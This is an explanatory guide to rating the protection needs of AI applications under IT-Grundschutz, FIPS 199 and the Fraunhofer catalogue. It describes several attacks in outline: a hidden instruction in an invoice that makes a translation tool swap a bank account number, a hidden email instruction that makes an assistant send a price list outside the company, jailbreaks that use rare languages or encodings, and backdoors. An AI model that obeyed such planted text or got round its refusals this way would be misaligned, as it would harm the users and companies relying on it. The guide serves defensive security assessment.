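# How to Assess the Security of AI Applications: Security Goals, Protection Needs and the Choice of Controls

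## What a protection needs assessment is

A protection needs assessment is a way to decide how much security an information system needs. The people responsible for the system rate, on a short scale, how much harm would result if an outsider read its data, someone altered the data, or the system stopped working. This rating, called the protection need, determines how closely they examine the system and which protective measures they pay for.

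Organisations use the procedure because they cannot afford to protect every application thoroughly. A mid-sized company or public authority may run dozens of AI applications, such as a website chatbot, a program that sorts incoming mail, an assistant that drafts replies to complaints and a model that flags suspicious invoices. Hiring skilled testers to attack each one and having a person check every output would cost more than most of these applications are worth, but giving them all the same modest protection would leave the few dangerous ones inadequately protected.

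Two government schemes gave the procedure its present form. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes IT-Grundschutz, a method with catalogues of standard safeguards. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, dates the first edition to 1994 in its profile *IT-Grundschutz*. In the United States, a 2002 law required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for sorting federal agencies' systems. The first was *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually cited as FIPS 199. NIST's bulletin on the standard, *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), calls the concept simple and well established: set priorities among systems, then protect each in proportion to how critical and sensitive it is.

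*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue first published in German in 2021, applies the rating from Germany's IT-Grundschutz scheme to six qualities of an AI application, including fairness, transparency and security.

### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose a company gives its staff an internal translation tool. An employee pastes in a text or uploads a file, a large language model translates it, and the employee sends the result on. The tool keeps a log of past translations so that staff can find them again.

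| Term | Meaning | In the translation tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI application | The whole system in use: model, data, prompts, surrounding software, connected tools and the people who act on its outputs | The language model, the developers' instructions to it, the web page, the log, and the employees who send translations on |
| Asset | Anything in or around the application whose loss or misuse would do harm | The contracts and personnel letters in the log |
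| Security goal | A property to preserve against attack or failure | Confidentiality: no outsider reads the texts |
| Damage scenario | A description of what would happen, and to whom, if a security goal were violated | A rival bidder reads a draft contract, and the company loses the deal |
| Protection need | A rating of how much damage the violation of a security goal could cause, before likelihood comes in | High for confidentiality, low for availability |
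| Threat | A way in which an attacker or a fault could violate a security goal | A thief logs in with an employee's password and copies the log |
| Risk | The combination of how likely a threat is to succeed and how much damage it would do | Considerable: the tool asks only for a password, and the log holds a year of contracts |
| Security requirement | A checkable statement of what the application must do or withstand | The tool keeps no text for longer than 24 hours |
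| Control | A technical or organisational measure that meets a security requirement | A program that empties the log every night |

The first of these terms is the widest. A language model on its own has no protection need worth rating, because the damage depends on what people use it for. The same model is nearly harmless when it translates canteen menus, but can do more damage when it translates contracts. Poretschkin and colleagues similarly assess the model within its surrounding software and for a given purpose, with little focus on the mathematics of the model itself.

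BSI's English translators call the rating a "protection requirement", which readers can confuse with a security requirement. The rating is a judgement about damage, whereas a security requirement is something a tester can check.

### The order of the steps

The schemes differ in detail, but an assessment of an AI application generally runs as follows.

1. Describe the application. The assessor lists the model, the data, the connected tools and the users, and notes which business task depends on them. In the 2008 version of its method, BSI also has the organisation name a person responsible for each application and record whether it processes personal data.
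2. Set the security goals. The usual three are confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered or destroyed anything without authority) and availability (the application works when people need it). For the translation tool, integrity includes the translation itself: nobody has made it depart from the original.
3. Rate the damage, separately for each goal. BSI's device is the question "What would happen if ...?", which the assessor puts to the people who run and use the application, since they usually have a good idea of the answer. The assessor writes down the reasons along with the rating, so that others can check it later.
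4. Pass the ratings on to the components. The server that stores the translation log takes over the application's high rating for confidentiality. BSI works outwards from applications to computers, rooms and communication links.
5. Analyse threats where the rating is high. For ordinary needs the authors of a safeguard catalogue have already done this work. In the words of a BSI safeguard text, *S 2.195 Creating a security concept*, the risk assessment there happens "implicitly". Components with high or very high needs call for a supplementary analysis.
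6. Derive security requirements from the threats, worded so that a tester can say yes or no.
7. Choose controls. The organisation starts from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for all systems with a given rating, and adds to it whatever the threat analysis calls for.
8. Accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the controls are in place. A named person does this. In the US scheme an authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and without that decision the system may not run.
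9. Repeat the assessment when the application, its use or the threats change.

The schemes differ most in steps 5 to 7. Under FIPS 199, an agency selects its first set of controls directly from the rating, then adjusts the set for specific threats, costs and local conditions. It determines the remaining risk only after implementing the controls and checking that they work. Poretschkin and colleagues put the risk analysis before the measures and skip it for any quality whose protection need is low. In both schemes, the damage rating comes first because it takes little effort and determines how much of the more laborious work follows.

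### Protection need and risk

FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The managers rate the potential impact as high if the sensor data are false or missing. Suppose, beyond what the standard describes, that the control system has no connection to any outside network and that only a handful of vetted engineers can enter the room. A successful attack is then unlikely, so the risk is smaller. The protection need is still high, because a successful attack would cause the same loss of power.

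The rating leaves out likelihood, even though it steers spending. Nextgov's *NIST releases draft security standard* (2003) reports that Ed Roback, who headed NIST's Computer Security Division, gave the official reason when the draft appeared. He said that every federal system faces some threat and that the threat changes every day. A rating of the possible harm therefore stays valid for longer.

Counting likelihood in the rating would also be circular, because likelihood at the power plant is low partly due to the controls. The locked door would lower the rating, and the lower rating would then be an argument for removing the lock. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) describes a related failure among firms that consider only expected economic loss. They assume that incidents are unlikely, accept sometimes very high risks, and repeatedly put off investing in security.

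The method cannot rank two systems with the same rating. A chatbot open to the whole internet and an archive that only three people can reach may both rate high for confidentiality, even though they do not face the same danger. The threat analysis in step 5 has to distinguish them. For this reason, FIPS 199 has agencies combine the rating with information on threats and vulnerabilities to assess risk.

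The rating may be lowered because circumstances limit the damage, but not because they make an attack unlikely. BSI illustrates its method with a fictitious agency of 150 employees. The agency's personnel data rate high for confidentiality, because disclosure could seriously harm the person concerned. They rate only normal for integrity, because staff notice errors quickly and can correct them, and normal for availability, because paper procedures can cover an outage of up to a week.

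Legal risk classes are something else again: lawmakers attach them to kinds of use, whatever rating an organisation has arrived at for itself.

### Security and safety

Security usually concerns attackers, while safety concerns harm from malfunction. If the translation tool turns "5 mg" into "50 mg" in a dosage leaflet because the model is poor, that is a safety problem, but if it does so because somebody has tampered with the leaflet, it is a security problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy numbered AI 100-2 E2025, covers security and leaves out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. Poretschkin and colleagues treat both, but in separate risk areas. "Functional safety" covers accidental injury or property damage, and "integrity and availability" covers falsified data and manipulation.

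A damage rating concerns consequences, so one scenario can often serve both the security team and the safety team. A patient who takes the wrong dose suffers the same harm whether the model made an error or an attacker manipulated it. The teams' work differs when they look for causes and remedies, because a better model may prevent the error and do nothing about the manipulation. Security and safety overlap more when a model can act as well as answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial text can hijack an agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools), and that the result may violate security or safety. A security goal can also be lost without an attacker, as when a server overheats and becomes unavailable.

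### The main attacks on AI

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into those on models that predict or classify and those on generative models, which produce text or images. Four groups of attack matter most for an assessment.

- In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes an input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong answer, often so slightly that a person sees nothing odd. Researchers have misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.
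- In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker interferes earlier, by inserting or altering training data or by changing the model's parameters directly. One variety plants a backdoor: the model behaves normally until a particular word or pattern turns up in the input.
- *Extraction* attacks recover information from a model, either passages of its training data or details of the model itself, such as its weights (the numbers it has learned). Vassilev and colleagues file these under "privacy", where traditional security specialists would speak of confidentiality.
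- In a *prompt injection*, the attacker writes text that overrides the instructions a developer has given to a generative model. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user. It is indirect if a third party hides the text in a document or web page that the application will read later, and then the victim is often the user.

An indirect injection against the translation tool could be very simple, with no need to steal a password or break into a server. A fraudster sends the company an invoice in a foreign language containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank account number with another. The employee, who cannot read the original, pays the wrong account.

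### Why an ordinary IT assessment is incomplete

An AI application is still software on a computer, and a thief with a stolen password can steal the data in its log as easily as from any other program. The older methods therefore remain necessary. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the underlying platforms to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, and Poretschkin and colleagues offer their catalogue as a supplement to IT security standards. The gaps in the older methods come mainly from two features of AI.

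The first is that the behaviour of a machine-learning system comes from data. A reviewer can check a payroll program's overtime rule by reading the code, but no line of code makes a language model copy account numbers faithfully. The reviewer has to infer the model's behaviour from tests, which cover only a sample of possible inputs. The things to protect now include the training data and whoever supplied them. Behaviour can also change without a new software release. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish concept drift, in which the inputs or outside conditions change until the application no longer meets its requirements, from model drift, in which a model that keeps learning during operation gets worse.

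The second feature is that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels", according to Vassilev and colleagues. Software engineers have long tried to keep the two apart, so that a program stores or displays a customer's letter but never follows instructions in it. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the customer's letter as one stretch of text. The network plan in BSI's method records computers, cables, protocols and outside connections, but it doesn't distinguish the fraudulent invoice from any other file. An assessor of an AI application has to ask who can write to each source of text the model reads.

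No standard product closes either gap. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and describe most defences as measures that people adopted because they seemed to work. They recommend designing the application on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output if it receives malicious input. The main concern is then what the model can access. A translation tool that only returns text to an employee can do less damage than one with access to the company's mail account.

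These features affect the rating as well as the threats. BSI's fictitious agency gave its personnel data a normal rating for integrity because staff would spot errors quickly. That reasoning fails for the translation tool, because most of its users cannot check its work and a fluent sentence with a wrong number looks like any other. An assessor who copies the agency's rating will set the tool's integrity rating too low.

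A system with normal protection needs may still require an additional security analysis. According to a glossary to IT-Grundschutz, *4 Glossary and definition of terms*, this analysis is compulsory if protection needs are raised, if the standard modules cannot adequately represent the system, or if the organisation uses the system in an untypical way. A company that uses a language model would therefore need the analysis if its safeguard catalogue covers mail servers and databases but has no entry for language models, even if it expects only modest damage.

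## Security goals for AI applications

Assessors who define "integrity" differently will rate the same application differently. The usual definitions come from information security and suit most parts of an AI application, but they need one addition for models that might follow instructions in any text they read.

### The three definitions

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure" and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The same law, quoted in Dover's *FISMA*, defines availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". A 2014 update kept the essentials of all three definitions.

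The important words are "authorized" and "improper". A clerk who corrects an address changes data without violating a security goal. An assessor can therefore recognise a violation only after establishing who may read, change or use what.

Some definitions of integrity written for AI don't require a change for integrity to be lost. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) counts integrity as preserved when nobody has tampered with the model and "the AI outputs are as expected". Under the second requirement, every mistake by a mediocre model is a loss of integrity, even if nobody has touched anything. Poretschkin and colleagues stay closer to the older meaning, which is that no unauthorised or unintended changes have occurred. That keeps poor quality separate from lost integrity, because a model that was poor from the start has not changed.

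The working definitions here keep the condition of authority:

- *Confidentiality*: only people and programs entitled to a piece of information obtain it, whether they open a file or get the model to repeat its contents.
- *Integrity*: neither an unauthorised person nor a fault has altered the data, the model or its instructions, and nobody without authority has determined what the application outputs or does.
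- *Availability*: people entitled to use the application can use it for its purpose when they need it.

The second half of the integrity definition was added to cover prompt injection. A prompt injection leaves the weights, the developer's instructions and the database unchanged, so a definition that covered only stored data would miss it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends the integrity goal to the input data, the model and the output.

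### The goals applied to each asset

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the example of an insurer's assistant. Claims officers ask it questions, and it looks up policy documents and claim files before answering. An officer may see only the claims in her own queue. The table gives one possible violation for each asset and goal. It also assumes, beyond the original example, that the insurer has trained the model further on old claims and lets it send e-mail. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and a tool permission is the model's right to use another program, here the mail server.

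| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A user questions the model until it repeats a claimant's medical history | Someone adds false examples, and the model learns to approve one garage's invoices | The insurer loses the old claims and cannot retrain the model |
| Weights | A competitor copies the file | An intruder swaps the file for one with a backdoor | The file is damaged and there is no backup |
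| System prompt | A user gets the assistant to print it, including the sum below which nobody checks a claim | An employee without authority deletes the rule against promising payment | A failed update removes the prompt, and the assistant will not start |
| Retrieved documents | An officer receives text from a claim outside her queue | A claimant uploads a letter with hidden instructions | An attacker adds so many long documents that the search no longer finds the relevant clause |
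| Outputs | The assistant gives one officer an answer it wrote for another | A hidden instruction turns "not covered" into "covered" | Answers arrive after the deadline for the decision |
| Tool permissions | A thief reads the key with which the assistant logs in to the mail server | Someone widens the permission from one mailbox to all of them | The key expires, and the assistant cannot send anything |

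Several of these violations can happen without a break-in. For the one under outputs and confidentiality, Darapaneni and colleagues point out that many systems store answers to save money and reuse them when somebody asks nearly the same question. If the stored answer contains details of a claim, the second officer sees them. Retrieval has a similar weakness because the search may not take into account who is asking. It usually uses vectors, lists of numbers that represent passages of text, and an attacker can recover most of the text from them. The vectors therefore need the same confidentiality as the documents.

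Keeping training data confidential conflicts with making a model useful, because a useful model answers from what it has learned. Villa and colleagues prove in their formal model that the current approach to keeping training data confidential is incompatible with this usefulness. They recommend leaving private data out of the training or showing the outputs only to people entitled to the data. The insurer's further training on old claims does neither, so any officer might receive details of any old claim, even if access to the original file is restricted.

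An attacker may misuse a tool permission without changing it, a distinction that the row on tool permissions does not show. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware-based protection for agents, therefore lists "tool-call integrity" as a separate goal.

 Under that goal, nobody alters the call or its parameters, and the call goes out only under the intended policy.

The cells also differ in importance. Kato and colleagues link the leak of a system prompt to one kind of outside harm, damage to reputation, but link a backdoor to twelve, including harm to medical care and critical infrastructure. An assessor still has to look at the particular case. A fraudster could learn from the insurer's prompt how much to claim without attracting a check, so a leak would harm more than the insurer's reputation.

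The availability of an AI application can depend on its running costs, which was rarely true of older systems. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which the attacker makes the application run up charges, for example through expensive loops of tool calls. The application may keep answering until its owner can no longer afford to run it.

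### The chatbot that learned to swear

In a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, Poretschkin and colleagues put integrity and availability in one risk area but ask for a separate risk analysis of each. They argue that the two overlap more in AI than in other software because an attacker can damage both through the data.

Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that keeps learning from its users. The users send it so many expletives that it begins to produce mainly expletives itself. It still answers promptly and shows no error, but they count its availability as impaired because the function is no longer provided "in its original form and quality". They refer to a press report on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist remarks in 2016.

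The older definitions partly support this reading. FIPS 199, as the archival research project InterPARES Trust quotes it, describes a loss of availability as a disruption of "access to or use of" information or a system. Customers can still reach the swearing chatbot, but the company can hardly use it for customer service. Kato and colleagues interpret availability just as broadly. Three of the four ways they list to lose it are drops in quality after an attack on the model or its inputs, and the fourth is overload.

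The broad reading of availability puts very different kinds of damage under one rating. If the translation tool from the previous section breaks down for a day, the employee notices and hires a translator. If the tool works at full speed but swaps the account number on an invoice, the employee pays a fraudster. An assessor who files both under availability might rate the second case as low as the first because the company can manage without the tool for a day. The remedies also differ. More computing capacity helps against overload, but the swearing chatbot has to be restored to an earlier version of its model.

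A better test is whether users notice the failure. A customer service chatbot that swears is obviously useless, and the company will switch it off, which is an outage in the ordinary sense. The Fraunhofer reading works for such conspicuous failures but works badly for errors that look like normal answers, which belong under integrity.

The chatbot case also belongs under integrity, because users were authorized to talk to the chatbot but not to change how it responded to others. The assessor can record the event under both goals without double-counting the damage, since the insults to customers fall under integrity and the days without a chatbot fall under availability.

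### Whether three goals are enough

Several recent frameworks add accountability, which means that people can trace an action to whoever is responsible for it. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, make it a distinct part of AI security, alongside protection from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. They do so because people now give their own permissions to agents and must be able to see, audit and control what the agents do with them. For example, if an agent working under an employee's account pays a dubious invoice, the payment log shows the employee's name. She may lose her job over a payment she didn't make, even though nobody has tampered with the log.

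In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add three goals to the usual three: authentication (verifying who is acting), authorisation (limiting each user or process to what it may do) and accountability. They apply all six to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars, and derive requirements and controls from each. Authentication, for example, leads to a login that requires several proofs of identity. The added goals correspond to threats on STRIDE, the checklist of six threat types used in their analysis. Authentication addresses impersonation, authorisation addresses users who gain excessive rights, and accountability addresses people who deny what they did. With all six goals, a developer who uses the checklist has a matching goal for every threat.

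Kato and colleagues extend the three goals the furthest. They add explainability, fairness of outputs, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness as goals within the system. They also list 20 further elements outside the system that concern people and society, such as privacy, copyright, medical care and the economy. They argue that AI can harm people who never use it, even when the system works perfectly. For example, a criminal who uses a language model to write malware benefits from the model's accuracy and availability.

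The argument for keeping only three goals, confidentiality, integrity and availability, is that the rating is meant to estimate damage. A missing password check causes damage only when an intruder reads, alters or blocks something, which violates one of these goals. Authentication and authorisation are therefore better treated as security requirements. An assessor who rated them as goals would count the same stolen file under confidentiality, again under authentication and perhaps a third time under authorisation.

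Accountability is harder to dismiss, because the employee with the dubious invoice is harmed even if the log is intact. The U.S. Code covers this case by including "nonrepudiation and authenticity" in integrity, which means that people cannot deny their own actions and that a record really comes from the person it names. A log that attributes the agent's payment to the employee does not meet this definition. The assessor can reach the same result by listing the log as an asset and asking what would happen if it were wrong or missing. Controllability, which Chang and colleagues want and which includes a way to stop an agent, is again a requirement.

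Effects on outsiders belong in the damage scenario, where the assessor states who is harmed. Kato and colleagues find that a loss of integrity can impair all six of the system properties they add, so those properties largely describe consequences. Their list is still valuable as a checklist. It includes 13 kinds of harm to people who do not use the AI, and an assessor who interviews only users could easily forget these people. The list does not yet include estimates of how severe each harm is.

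Using only three goals is also more practical. With the six assets in the table above, three goals give 18 combinations to consider. The six goals of Zhang and colleagues would give 36, and the 29 elements of the AI Security Map would give 174, which few organisations would assess carefully.

Villa and colleagues defend the three goals on theoretical grounds, as still the most meaningful way to describe both the safety and the security of AI. Their model contains a condition φ that is true if a result is acceptable and false if it is not. An attacker wins by making the application produce a result for which φ is false. The condition can have parts, so that

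φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂,

where φ₁ stands for helpfulness, φ₂ for harmlessness, and the whole is false as soon as either part is. Confidentiality, integrity and availability all fit into φ. But users, developers and regulators may disagree about which results are acceptable, and the mathematics cannot tell them whose φ to use. A fourth or fifth goal would not settle that disagreement either.

Dividing integrity into subtypes is less contentious. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) keeps the three goals as fundamental but distinguishes four kinds of integrity for agents: of the objective, of stored state and knowledge, of actions and their authorisation, and of the distinction between trusted and untrusted sources. An assessor can use these as prompts when writing damage scenarios and still give integrity a single rating. Fairness and similar qualities can be assessed separately. *Trustworthy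 Agentic AI* (2026), like the Fraunhofer catalogue, treats security as one of six dimensions of trustworthiness.

Three goals are therefore enough for rating damage, provided the assessor also considers people harmed outside the organisation. They do not cover the malware case, in which all three goals are still met.

### Three hard cases

An employee asks an AI assistant to summarise her inbox. A message from a stranger contains a hidden instruction to send the company's internal price list to an outside address, and the assistant complies. Every ordinary access check succeeds because the employee is allowed to read the price list and send e-mail, and the assistant acts with her permissions.

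Integrity is lost first, because a stranger with no authority determined what the assistant did. Confidentiality is lost when the list reaches the stranger, who, unlike the employee, has no right to read it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) similarly separates defences that stop untrusted input from influencing tool calls from those that stop sensitive data from reaching untrusted recipients. Either goal can fail alone. Only integrity would have been lost if the hidden instruction had sent the list to a colleague entitled to it, and only confidentiality if the employee had mistyped an address herself. The loss of integrity affects the employee, whose assistant followed someone else's instruction. The company loses confidentiality, as would the customers if the file contained their data.

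When a competitor copies a model, it violates the owner's confidentiality, even though the owner still has the weights and the model works as well as before. The U.S. Code's definition of confidentiality expressly includes proprietary information, and Zhang and colleagues also classify model theft as a confidentiality violation. The damage is the owner's lost advantage over competitors. If the owner had published the weights for anyone to download, copying them would not violate confidentiality because it would not break any restriction.

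The case is less clear if the competitor never accesses the file, but asks the model many thousands of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Each answer went to a paying customer who was entitled to it. The owner can call this a violation only after setting a limit on what customers may collect or do with the answers. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest that any limit on queries be based on how many an attacker would need to reconstruct sensitive information.

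The owner may also lose more than exclusivity, because an attacker with a copy of the model can test manipulated inputs in private until one works, then use that input on the original. For this reason, Poretschkin and colleagues treat the confidentiality of weights partly as a means of protecting integrity. If the model is a fraud detector, the owner could lose far more than a few sales, and the banks that rely on it would suffer too.

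**A user obtains forbidden content.** Someone asks a public chatbot for help forging a doctor's certificate and gets it. The system has disclosed no secret, nobody has altered it, and it is running normally. Whether this violates a security goal depends on who forbade the content and how.

If only the law forbids what a user asks a chatbot to do, and the provider never told the chatbot to refuse, no security goal has failed. The user got what he wanted, and the harm falls on his employer. The U.S. Code lists unauthorised "use" among the things to guard against, but only to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The provider should still record the harm as misuse and decide what to do about it. Kato and colleagues are right that an assessment confined to these three goals would miss it.

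If the provider did set a rule and the user bypassed it, the provider's integrity goal has failed, because the user overrode the provider's instructions without authority. Villa and colleagues describe how this can happen without any defect in the software. Developers train a model to refuse requests mostly in common languages and plain text. A user who puts the request in a rare language or an unusual encoding may get an answer, because the model can interpret the request but has not learned to refuse it in that form. They describe this as a loss of safety that becomes a security problem. The user has lost nothing in either version, so an assessor who asks only about harm to users will miss this failure.

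### How to word a goal

A goal is useful if people can agree afterwards whether somebody has violated it. For the insurer's assistant, a bad wording would be:

> The assistant treats claims data confidentially.

A good one would be:

> No content of a claim file reaches anyone except the officers assigned to that claim and their supervisor.

Suppose an officer finds a sentence from a colleague's claim in one of her answers. Under the bad wording, the developers could reply that both officers work for the insurer and are bound to secrecy. The good wording rules out this reply because it names the asset, the people entitled to it and the event that must not occur. It also covers every route the text might take, including stored answers, logs and e-mails.

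Poretschkin and colleagues offer questions that help to word security goals. For any data whose disclosure or alteration could harm the application, they ask who may see or change it, how often, for what reason and under what other conditions. For availability, they ask for figures such as the longest acceptable outage and the slowest acceptable response. An operator can tell when a goal such as "officers are never without the assistant for more than four hours on a working day" has not been met, which is not possible with "the assistant is highly available".

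A goal should not include the means of achieving it. "The insurer encrypts all claim files" describes a control, and the insurer could comply fully while the assistant read out decrypted files to the wrong officers. Test figures belong in the requirements rather than the goal. For example, Zhang and colleagues require a model to keep at least 80 per cent of its normal performance under specified attacks. A tester can check that figure but can't tell from it who would be hurt if the model failed to see a pedestrian.

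## Rating the damage: scales for protection needs

Any claims officer would call it bad if an outsider obtained a claim file from the insurer's assistant, but might also use that word for a wrong address or an afternoon of slow responses. To turn such answers into ratings, an assessor works out the consequences of each damage scenario and compares them with thresholds the organisation has written down beforehand.

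### The IT-Grundschutz scale

In Standard 100-2, BSI (2008) distinguishes three levels of protection need. The need is *normal* if the damage would be limited and calculable, *high* if it could be considerable, and *very high* if it could be catastrophic and threaten the organisation's survival. These definitions alone leave a lot to personal judgement, so BSI describes each level for six kinds of damage. One concerns "informational self-determination", a term from German law for a person's right to decide how others use data about them.

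| Damage scenario | Normal | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of laws, regulations or contracts | Minor consequences, small contractual penalties at most | Substantial consequences, high contractual penalties | Fundamental violation of the law, or ruinous liability |
| Impairment of informational self-determination | Misuse of the data could harm a person's social standing or finances | It could harm them seriously | It could endanger a person's life, health or freedom |
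| Physical injury | Does not appear possible | Nobody can absolutely rule it out | Serious injury or death is possible |
| Impaired ability to perform tasks | Those concerned would tolerate it; acceptable downtime is more than 24 hours | Some of them would not tolerate it; 1 to 24 hours | None of them would tolerate it; less than one hour |
| Negative internal or external effects | Slight or purely internal loss of reputation | Considerable loss of reputation | Loss of reputation across a state or country, which may threaten the organisation's existence |
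| Financial consequences | The organisation can accept the loss | Considerable loss, but the organisation survives | The loss threatens the organisation's existence |

The assessor checks the leaked claim file against each row of the table. The file contains a medical history, so the leak breaks data protection law and could seriously harm the claimant's standing, and the assessor rates both rows high. The insurer can continue its work and bear the cost. One of the officers then mentions that a few claimants are hiding from a violent former partner and that their files contain the new address. A leak could therefore lead to injury, which raises that row to very high. Because the worst row sets the overall rating, confidentiality is also rated very high.

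A security specialist would probably not have thought of those claimants, so it makes sense to ask the people who work with the files. The assessor needn't question everybody. In the successor, Standard 200-2, BSI (2017) considers a few suitable contacts sufficient. The insurer could also keep the files of people in hiding out of the assistant. The rating would then legitimately fall back to high, because a leak would do less damage. BSI similarly recommends dividing complex business processes so that only a few parts carry the high rating.

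BSI asks for realistic scenarios, and the row on physical injury should be read that way. A workable test is whether the injury follows from the violation without a second, unrelated accident. An employee who falls on the stairs on the way to a colleague because the chatbot is down would not meet this test. Taken literally, "nobody can absolutely rule it out" would cover such falls too and put almost every application at high.

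Standard 200-2 keeps the six scenarios and almost all the thresholds. The main difference is in downtime, where "normal" now means 24 to 72 hours instead of anything above 24. An application that people can do without for a week therefore no longer fits any level in the table. For such applications, an organisation may add a fourth level at the bottom, which BSI suggests calling "uncritical".

### Setting the thresholds

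BSI expects each organisation to adapt the table. In its example, a loss of €200,000 may be trivial for a large company, while a loss of €10,000 can threaten the existence of a small one. It therefore suggests expressing the financial limits as a percentage of sales, profit or a similar figure. With annual revenue R and two percentages a and b, a loss D would rate as

- normal if D < aR,
- high if aR ≤ D < bR,
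- very high if D ≥ bR.

BSI does not give percentages. Suppose two organisations both choose 0.2 per cent for a and 5 per cent for b. A company with revenue of €200 million then has limits of €400,000 and €10 million, so a loss of €200,000 is rated normal. A workshop with revenue of €200,000 has limits of €400 and €10,000, so a loss of €10,000 is rated very high.

Revenue is only a rough guide to what an organisation can survive. A wholesaler with revenue of €200 million might make a profit of 1 per cent, or €2 million a year. A loss of €10 million would equal five years' profit, and the firm could go bankrupt well before the loss reached the upper limit. Profit or cash reserves are a better basis for that limit. A public authority would have to use its budget.

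The lower limit matters more often, because it determines which applications get a closer analysis. BSI advises keeping in mind that the standard safeguards should be enough for normal protection needs, so management can set the limit at the largest loss for which it would be content with those safeguards. It should do this before anyone rates an application. Otherwise a department that wants to avoid the closer analysis can argue for a limit just above its own loss figure.

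Downtime limits need a similar adjustment. An office may cope with one 24-hour outage but not with one every few days, so BSI advises specifying the availability requirement in detail where outages could add up. Factories often need shorter limits than offices.

BSI also offers a cross-check based on how important the application is to the work. Importance is normal if staff could do the task another way at acceptable extra expense, high if the extra expense would be significant, and very high if they could not do the task at all. This check is useful for AI because the alternative tends to disappear. An insurer that has halved its claims department since introducing the assistant can no longer go back to processing claims by hand, so its need for availability has risen even though the software has not changed.

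The department that runs an application may not notice such a change. BSI therefore gives management a corrective role. If the person responsible for an application considers its protection need normal, management may rate it higher because it sees the whole business process.

### Two levels instead of three

BSI is replacing IT-Grundschutz with a revised scheme, Grundschutz++. Puppe reports in *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++* that the catalogue appeared on 1 January 2026 and that the first method guide, which followed later, is for pilot projects only. The new scale is shorter, and Johannes Oppelt of BSI lists only "normal" and "hoch" (high) for protection needs in the slides *Grundschutz++*. The catalogue also has two levels. In *Grundschutz++ trifft Kommune*, a talk on what the scheme means for local authorities, Lange (2026) counts 998 requirements, 772 at the normal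 level and 226 at a raised one.

BSI warned against such a short scale in 2017. It wrote that one or two categories are usually too coarse, while five or more are hard to tell apart and add work to both rating and auditing.

Losing a level changes little about which processes need further analysis. Under the old scheme, high and very high ratings both led to an additional analysis. Under the new one, a process with a high rating needs a separate risk analysis, according to *IT-Grundschutz zu Grundschutz++* (Reinhardt, 2026), a consultant's presentation based on a BSI discussion paper. But the shorter scale no longer ranks the serious cases. A leak that embarrasses a claimant and a leak that lets a violent man find her both rate high. An organisation with thirty high ratings will have to consult the written reasons for them to decide where to begin.

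Both scales will be in use for some years. Puppe writes in a later article, also titled *Grundschutz++*, that certification under Grundschutz++ starts on 1 January 2027 and that the old version remains valid until the end of 2028. Oppelt's timetable allows certification under the old version until October 2031.

### The American notation

FIPS 199, the US standard for federal systems, also has three levels: low, moderate and high. They stand for a limited, a serious, and a severe or catastrophic adverse effect on an organisation's operations, its assets or individuals. The standard sets no limits in hours or money, but it does separate moderate from high for harm to people. Significant harm is moderate unless it involves death or life-threatening injury, which makes it high.

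An agency writes the result as a "security category", or SC, with one level for each security goal:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

For the sensor data in the power plant described earlier, this gives

SC = {(confidentiality, not applicable), (integrity, high), (availability, high)}.

The managers see no harm in an outsider reading the sensor values, so they can rate confidentiality as "not applicable" for this type of information. No other security goal can get that rating. A whole system cannot get it either, and is rated at least low for each goal.

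The notation is worth borrowing because it is brief and, unlike a label such as "high-need application", shows which goal drives the rating. For example, a website chatbot rated "high" only because customers expect answers at night needs spare capacity more than encryption.

### The Fraunhofer scale and the case of reliability

In the Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues rate the protection need for each of their six dimensions of trustworthiness as low, medium or high. A low rating ends the examination of that dimension, because they see no significant risks left to address. For example, an assessor can skip fairness if an industrial application doesn't process personal data and its results don't significantly affect people. If the rating is medium or high, the assessor analyses the risks in every risk area of the dimension.

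The same word can therefore mean different things in different schemes.

| Scheme | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-Grundschutz | Normal | High | Very high |
| Grundschutz++ | Normal | None | High |
| FIPS 199 | Low | Moderate | High |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Low | Medium | High |

"High" is the middle level in IT-Grundschutz but the top level in the other scales. An application rated "normal" under IT-Grundschutz still gets the full set of standard safeguards, while a "low" rating in the Fraunhofer catalogue means that no further examination takes place. "Low" is therefore closer to BSI's optional "uncritical" level than to "normal". A company that translates its existing "normal" ratings into "low" would skip examinations it should carry out.

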